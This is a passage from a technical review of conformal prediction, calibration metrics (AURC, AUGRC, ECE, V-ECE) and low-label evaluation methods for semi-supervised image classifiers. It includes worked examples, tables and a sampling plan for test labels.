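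SemiCP is still easy to try on an accurate model, since it needs no further training and takes only a few milliseconds once the model's outputs are available. The unlabelled calibration images should be kept out of training, as they were in these experiments, because a model trained on its own pseudo-labels for them will give them lower scores than it gives new images.

### Calibrating with the training labels

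*Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (Mazuelas, 2025) reuses the training labels, which removes the need for held-out labels. Some labels are still necessary, because earlier work proved that calibrating with unlabelled images alone gives prediction sets that are either uninformative or unreliable.

For every unlabelled calibration image $x_i$ and every class $y$, the method chooses a weight $w_i(y)$. The weights for each image add up to 1, like probabilities. They should make the $n$ calibration images look like a sample from the same distribution as $m$ labelled training images $(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$. Formally, the weights minimise

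$$\sup_{f}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y} w_i(y)\,f(x_i,y) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\right|$$

which is the largest difference between the two sets over a family of test functions $f$. One such function might equal 1 for a snowy photograph of a dog and 0 for anything else. If 12% of the training images are snowy photographs of dogs, the weights should give about the same share to snowy dogs in the calibration set. The threshold then comes from the nonconformity scores of all image-class pairs, counted according to their weights.

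Reusing training labels usually fails because the classifier has fitted them and appears to make no mistakes on them. Mazuelas avoids this by using those labels only to learn how classes relate to images and computing the scores on images the classifier has not seen.

The next table gives set coverage for a 90% target with 1,000 calibration images. The forest data are measurements instead of images.

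| Data | Held-out true labels | Mazuelas | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Clothing photographs | 90% | 91% | 80% |
| Forest types | 90% | 89% | 62% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 90% | 85% | 69% |

Pseudo-labels came close on CIFAR-10 because the classifier's error rate was only 4%. They did poorly elsewhere, which shows how much the weights add. The method did worst on the letters, which have 26 classes, and its theoretical guarantee also weakens as the number of classes grows.

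It also takes more computation than SemiCP. With up to ten classes and 3,000 calibration images, finding the weights took tens to hundreds of seconds. For 4,000 CIFAR-100 images, the method would have to find 400,000 weights, which Zhou and colleagues consider a serious obstacle for large datasets.

The method reduces the need for calibration labels but still needs enough training labels. In these tests it matched the calibration images to 1,000 labelled training examples. Part of the error bound shrinks with $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training labels, so that part would be five times as large with 40 labels as with 1,000. For a project that small, ordinary split conformal prediction with 10 or 20 held-out labels is the safer choice, because its average guarantee holds however inaccurate the classifier is.

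## Checking a confidence estimate with few test labels

Checking whether a confidence score works requires comparing it with true labels on images not used in training. A project that began with a few hundred labels may be able to get only one or two hundred more for this check. A sample of that size can reveal large failures, but some of the usual measures are unreliable on it.

### Choosing what to measure

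The right measure depends on how the confidence score will be used. E-AURC suits comparing two scores on the same model's predictions. If people will read the score as a probability, its calibration must be checked, usually with ECE. If a system will classify a fixed share of images (the coverage) and pass the rest to a person, the error rate on the images it classifies matters most. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classifiers, reports this rate at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

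Some users choose a target error rate instead of a target coverage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives a measure for this case that would also work for images. The paper sets a cut-off for each of several target error rates, then averages the distance between each target and the error rate among accepted predictions on the test set. If the target is 5% and 8% of the accepted predictions are wrong, the distance is 3 points. ECE averages over all levels of confidence, so it could be low even when the error rate at the chosen cut-off is far from its target.

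An error rate estimated from a small sample is uncertain. If a user labels 100 accepted predictions and finds five mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 11.3%. The user would need 59 labels to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, even if every prediction were correct.

These measures also give every mistake the same weight. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC and E-AURC, even though one makes more harmful mistakes. Someone who screens skin lesions should therefore count missed cancers separately from false alarms.

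### How a few confident mistakes dominate AURC

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite AURC as a weighted error rate. With the $n$ predictions in order of falling confidence, and $e_i$ equal to 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\left(\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

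A mistake near the top of the order has a very large weight. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a flaw and propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. At each coverage, it divides the number of accepted mistakes by all $n$ images instead of by the number accepted:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right)$$

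The table shows how much one mistake adds to each measure on a test set of 100 images.

| Position of the mistake | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0519 | 0.0100 |
| 50th | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| 100th | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With 100 test images, moving one mistake from 50th place to first in the confidence ranking raises AURC by 0.045. In the running example, the full ranking method reduced E-AURC by only 0.016, so the position of a single mistake could hide that improvement or create a false one.

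On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a confidence score based on dropout with a model trained to abstain. The model trained to abstain had higher accuracy and separated right from wrong predictions better, but the dropout score had the better AURC. This happened because the abstaining model was very confident in a handful of its 446 mistakes. Many of the images that model got wrong most confidently were ambiguous or mislabelled. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the datasets.

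For large samples, AUGRC also separates accuracy from ranking. If $a$ is the accuracy and $R$ is the probability that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-R)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

With an accuracy of 0.8 and $R = 0.85$, the ranking contributes 0.024 and the unavoidable part is 0.020. E-AURC has no such simple relation to accuracy.

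Weighting confident mistakes heavily is reasonable if a system will classify only the few per cent of images it is most confident about. For higher coverages and small test sets, AUGRC is the safer summary because one mislabelled image is less likely to determine the result.

A small sample also makes AURC inaccurate in general. Its estimated weights are slightly biased, and Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$, which falls only about sevenfold from 100 labels to 10,000. Ties are another difficulty for scores such as training consistency, because the order of tied images is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* averages the risk over random orderings of each tied group.

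### Why a calibrated model can have an ECE of 10%

Suppose a model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and its true accuracy is 80%, so its true calibration error is zero. A user tests it on 100 labelled images, divided into ten bins of ten. A bin shows no gap between confidence and accuracy only if exactly eight of its ten predictions are right, which happens 30% of the time. If seven or nine are right, the gap is 0.1. The expected gap is 0.097.

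ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps without their signs, so bins that are too high do not cancel bins that are too low. The expected ECE of this perfectly calibrated model is therefore 9.7%. With $m$ images per bin and accuracy $a$, the value is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,a(1-a)}{\pi m}}$$

which gives the following results for ten equal bins and an accuracy of 80%.

| Test labels | Expected ECE of a calibrated model |
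|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7% |
| 200 | 7.0% |
| 500 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |

The bias is smaller when confidence varies. If half the bins have a confidence of 0.98 and the other half have 0.62, the expected ECE with 100 labels is 7.8%.

The bias also makes real differences between models harder to detect. If a second model has the same accuracy but a confidence of 0.9 on every image, its true ECE is 10%. With 100 labels, its measured ECE averages 12.1%, only about 2.5 points above the calibrated model's. If the two models were tested on separate sets of 100 images, the second would have the lower measured ECE about a quarter of the time.

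Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020) found the same bias in simulations based on real networks, and it was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias can lead to the wrong choice of correction method. For each of ten networks, they used ECE to pick the best of three corrections, including temperature scaling. The usual version of ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, led to the same choice as their more accurate reference for only three networks. A version that uses as many equally filled bins as possible without accuracy falling from one bin to the next led to the same choice for seven.

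A semi-supervised method that only raises accuracy could also seem to improve calibration, because the bias in ECE falls as accuracy rises above 50%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows this for a version of ECE with squared gaps, and the ordinary version behaves similarly. With 100 labels in ten bins, a calibrated model that is right 70% of the time in every bin has an expected ECE of 11%, compared with 6% for one that is right 95% of the time.

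Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide errors. If the model is overconfident by 10 points on half the images in a bin and underconfident by 10 on the other half, the bin's gap is zero. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates these two effects and concludes that measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average. Hanada and Futami show that the two effects balance when the number of bins is proportional to the cube root of the number of labels. With a constant of 1, this suggests about five bins for 100 labels, though the theory doesn't specify the constant.

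Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins. Their method uses some of the labels to learn whether the model is over- or underconfident at each level of confidence, and measures the gap on the others. For a prediction with confidence $\kappa_i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the first group of labels suggests overconfidence and −1 if it suggests underconfidence. For the question of whether a prediction is right, the estimate is

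$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\bigl(\kappa_i - (1-e_i)\bigr)$$

For a calibrated model, this estimate averages zero whatever the signs are. For the model with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, it averages 0.1 if the signs are right and less if some are wrong. On average, the estimate therefore never exceeds the true calibration error, although the estimate from a single sample can be too high. A low value does not prove good calibration, because a few dozen labels may give the wrong signs. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest case.

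With 100 labels, the simplest useful check is average confidence minus accuracy, keeping the sign. It can miss overconfidence on some images that cancels underconfidence on others, but it has no upward bias and shows whether the model is overconfident overall.

### Comparing two methods

Two methods should be tested on the same images to remove some of the chance variation. If they predict different classes on 15% of images, a random test set of 200 would contain about 30 such images, and the difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The other 170 labels cannot affect that difference, because on those images both methods are right or both are wrong. Labelling 50 images chosen at random from those where the methods disagree would instead give a margin of about 4 points. This shortcut works for accuracy but not for calibration, which also depends on the images where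 the methods agree.

Results also depend on which images are labelled for training and on the random seed, as FixMatch showed when its error rates varied widely with 40 labels. A good comparison would repeat training with, for example, five draws of the labelled set and two seeds per draw. Both methods would use the same draws and seeds, and the report would list the difference between them in every run, as well as the median and range.

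Each measure should be calculated separately for each run. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) calculates AURC for each of five test folds, then reports the mean and standard deviation. Pooling all the predictions into one curve can give a noticeably different AURC, because each fold has its own temperature and a confidence of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in every fold.

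Extra training runs do not make up for a small test set. If ten runs use the same 100 test images, their results share the sampling error from those images, and averaging the ten ECE values does not remove the upward bias.

### Validation labels that a real project would not have

A validation set is labelled data used to choose settings, such as a threshold or the length of training. Oliver and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, warned that semi-supervised studies tuned their methods on validation sets much larger than their labelled training sets, which a project with few labels could not do.

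"Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms" calculates that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, could take nearly 20,000 labels. That figure is for the worst case. At 80% accuracy about 6,000 would be enough, which is still more than the whole labelled set in most of these experiments. The paper also compares models trained with 1,000 labels on SVHN, the house-number dataset, using random validation sets of different sizes. Sets of 1,000 images were large enough to tell some of the methods apart, but sets of 100 were not, even when the methods were compared on the same images.

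*DMT* (2020) tunes on 200 CIFAR-10 images instead of the usual 5,000. To detect smaller differences, it replaces accuracy with the average probability that the model assigns to the true class. This measure is a bad way to choose a confidence method because it rewards overconfidence. With two classes and an accuracy of 80%, a calibrated model with a constant confidence of 0.8 scores 0.68. Raising every confidence to 0.99 increases the score to 0.79 without correcting any predictions.

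Choosing the best checkpoint on a small set also exaggerates performance. If 20 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80% and their results on 100 labels varied independently, the best would score about 87%. Real checkpoints from one run share most of their mistakes, so the exaggeration is smaller but still present.

### Li and Qin's study of medical segmentation

Li and Qin connect overconfident models with overconfident reporting. They study models that assign a class to every voxel, or small cube, of a three-dimensional scan. Their method, TCSeg, treats confidence and disagreement as separate measures of reliability.

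The network has two decoders, which turn shared internal features into predictions, and a teacher copy of each. This gives four sets of class probabilities for every voxel $v$. Confidence is the largest class probability after averaging:

$$C(v) = \max_k \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} p_m(k \mid v)$$

TCSeg measures disagreement by summing the absolute differences between the two decoders' probabilities over all classes. It does this once for the trained decoders and once for their teacher copies. It also compares how closely each decoder's features for the voxel match the average features of each class. TCSeg uses a confident pseudo-label only if $C(v)$ is at least 0.85 and every disagreement is below a small tolerance.

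Suppose one decoder and its teacher give "organ" a probability of 0.99, and the other decoder and its teacher give it 0.75. The average is 0.87, so a confidence threshold of 0.85 would accept the voxel. But the disagreement is 0.24 for each of the two classes, or 0.48 in total, so TCSeg rejects the voxel. The rule can't detect a mistake when both decoders agree on it, and sharing an encoder makes such mistakes more likely.

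The two measures also guide the rest of the training. Each decoder learns from the other's accepted pseudo-labels, and a further loss aligns the two decoders' features and predictions. TCSeg also pastes unreliable regions into labelled scans so that the network trains on them in new surroundings.

Li and Qin are also concerned that some studies choose checkpoints on the test set, so they report the median and maximum of five runs for both the final and the best checkpoint. The table gives TCSeg's median Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines, in per cent.

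| Scans | Labelled scans | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left atrium of the heart | 8 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Left atrium of the heart | 16 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Pancreas | 6 | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| Pancreas | 12 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

With six labelled pancreas scans, using the best checkpoint instead of the final one raises TCSeg's score by 1.1 points. When both methods are scored at their best checkpoints, TCSeg leads CC-Net, the next-best method, by only 0.3 points. Comparing TCSeg's final checkpoint with CC-Net's best would put CC-Net ahead, so differences in reporting can affect a comparison more than differences between methods.

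The five-run protocol is a clear improvement, but at least one figure in the paper's summary is wrong. For eight labelled heart scans, the paper reports a median of 90.28, a mean of 89.86 and a standard deviation of 0.12, but a mean can't be more than one standard deviation from the median. Listing all five results would have made the mistake easier to find. Reporting the final checkpoint doesn't stop researchers from using the test set to choose other settings.

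Li and Qin report neither ECE nor AURC, so their study provides little direct evidence about calibration and doesn't show whether TCSeg's confidence predicts its mistakes better. Removing the disagreement measure lowered the average Dice score from 86.2 to 85.7, and removing confidence lowered it to 85.2. On the pancreas scans, the pseudo-labels also covered far more of the organ, with recall rising from 0.56–0.64 to above 0.86. These results suggest that the two measures together select better pseudo-labels.

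### Using unlabelled images in the evaluation

Unlabelled images can add to a small test set if several classifiers are available for the same task. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, introduce a method called SSME. It treats the probabilities from all the classifiers as one point $s$ for each example, and assumes that each true class has its own distribution of points. The method then works as follows:

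1. It places each labelled example in its true class and gives each unlabelled one a provisional class, based on the classifiers' average probabilities.
2. It estimates the density of points $f_k(s)$ and the share of examples $\pi_k$ for each class $k$.
3. It updates the class probabilities of each unlabelled example with the formula below, and repeats the second and third steps until the 1,000-round limit.
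4. It draws labels for the unlabelled examples from these probabilities, calculates accuracy or ECE as if they were true, and averages over many draws.

$$P(y = k \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k f_k(s)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(s)}$$

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and an unlabelled image lies where the density of cats is four times that of dogs. Then 80% of images drawn at that point are cats, so a classifier that predicts "cat" there is right 80% of the time.

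With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 points over five two-class tasks, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. Its estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) were off by an average of 1.9 points, about the same as estimates from 539 labels alone. The error from using labels alone was 5.6 times SSME's with 20 labels but only 1.6 times with 100, so SSME's advantage shrinks quickly as labels are added.

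None of the tests used images. The tasks involved health records, online comments, molecules and text, with at most four classes. Three classifiers on a ten-class task would produce 27-dimensional points, and Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that their density estimation scales poorly. The method also requires the labelled and unlabelled examples to come from the same distribution.

SSME doesn't assume that classifiers make independent errors, and the classifiers in these tests were often highly correlated. But it still has to infer the classes from the classifiers' scores. If every classifier confidently classifies a cluster of dog images as cats, and no labelled example comes from that cluster, SSME will probably count those predictions as correct. It is most useful for comparing several different models when 20 to 50 labels are available.

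### How to spend 200 test labels

Suppose a system will answer on the most confident 80% of images. The user can label 200 images from a pool of several thousand that the model has not trained on, even through pseudo-labels. A purely random sample would contain few images that are confident but unstable, where a second signal might reveal mistakes that confidence misses. The following plan includes more of them without distorting the overall error rate:

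1. Fix the model, the confidence score and the cut-off before labelling anything. Without a separate validation set, use the final checkpoint.
2. Calculate a stability score for every image in the pool, such as how often earlier checkpoints disagree with the final prediction. Among the images above the cut-off, call the least stable tenth "unstable".
3. Label 100 images drawn at random from the whole pool.
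4. Label 50 more at random from the confident and unstable images, and 50 more from the confident and stable ones.
5. Ask a second person to label all the confident mistakes and a similar number of confident right predictions, without seeing the model's answers. Checking only the mistakes could only lower the error rate.
6. Calculate the error rate in each group, and weight it by the group's share of the pool.

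The results might look like this:

| Group | Share of pool | Labelled | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and stable | 72% | 122 | 4 | 3.3% |
| Confident and unstable | 8% | 58 | 17 | 29.3% |
| Below the cut-off | 20% | 20 | 11 | 55.0% |

The unstable images make up a tenth of those the system would answer on, so its error rate is 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 29.3%, or 5.9%, with a margin of about 3 points. Dividing the 21 mistakes by the 180 labelled images would give 11.7%, because unstable images are overrepresented in the sample.

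The same weighting gives an overall accuracy of 84%, with a margin of about 5 points. The user can calculate average confidence over the whole pool without labels. If this average is 93%, the model is overconfident by about 9 points, more than chance would easily explain. Dividing the 200 labels into ten bins to calculate ECE would add little information.

In this example, stability clearly adds information, since the unstable predictions are wrong about nine times as often as the stable ones. The user could also pass the unstable predictions to a person, which would reduce coverage to 72% and the error rate to about 3.3%. Because the user would be basing that decision on the test labels, they would need to check the new error rate on fresh labels.

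The stable group needs its 122 labels because reinforced mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed there. If the model confidently misclassified a cluster containing 1% of the pool, and the whole cluster fell in this group, the sample would have an 82% chance of including at least one of its images.
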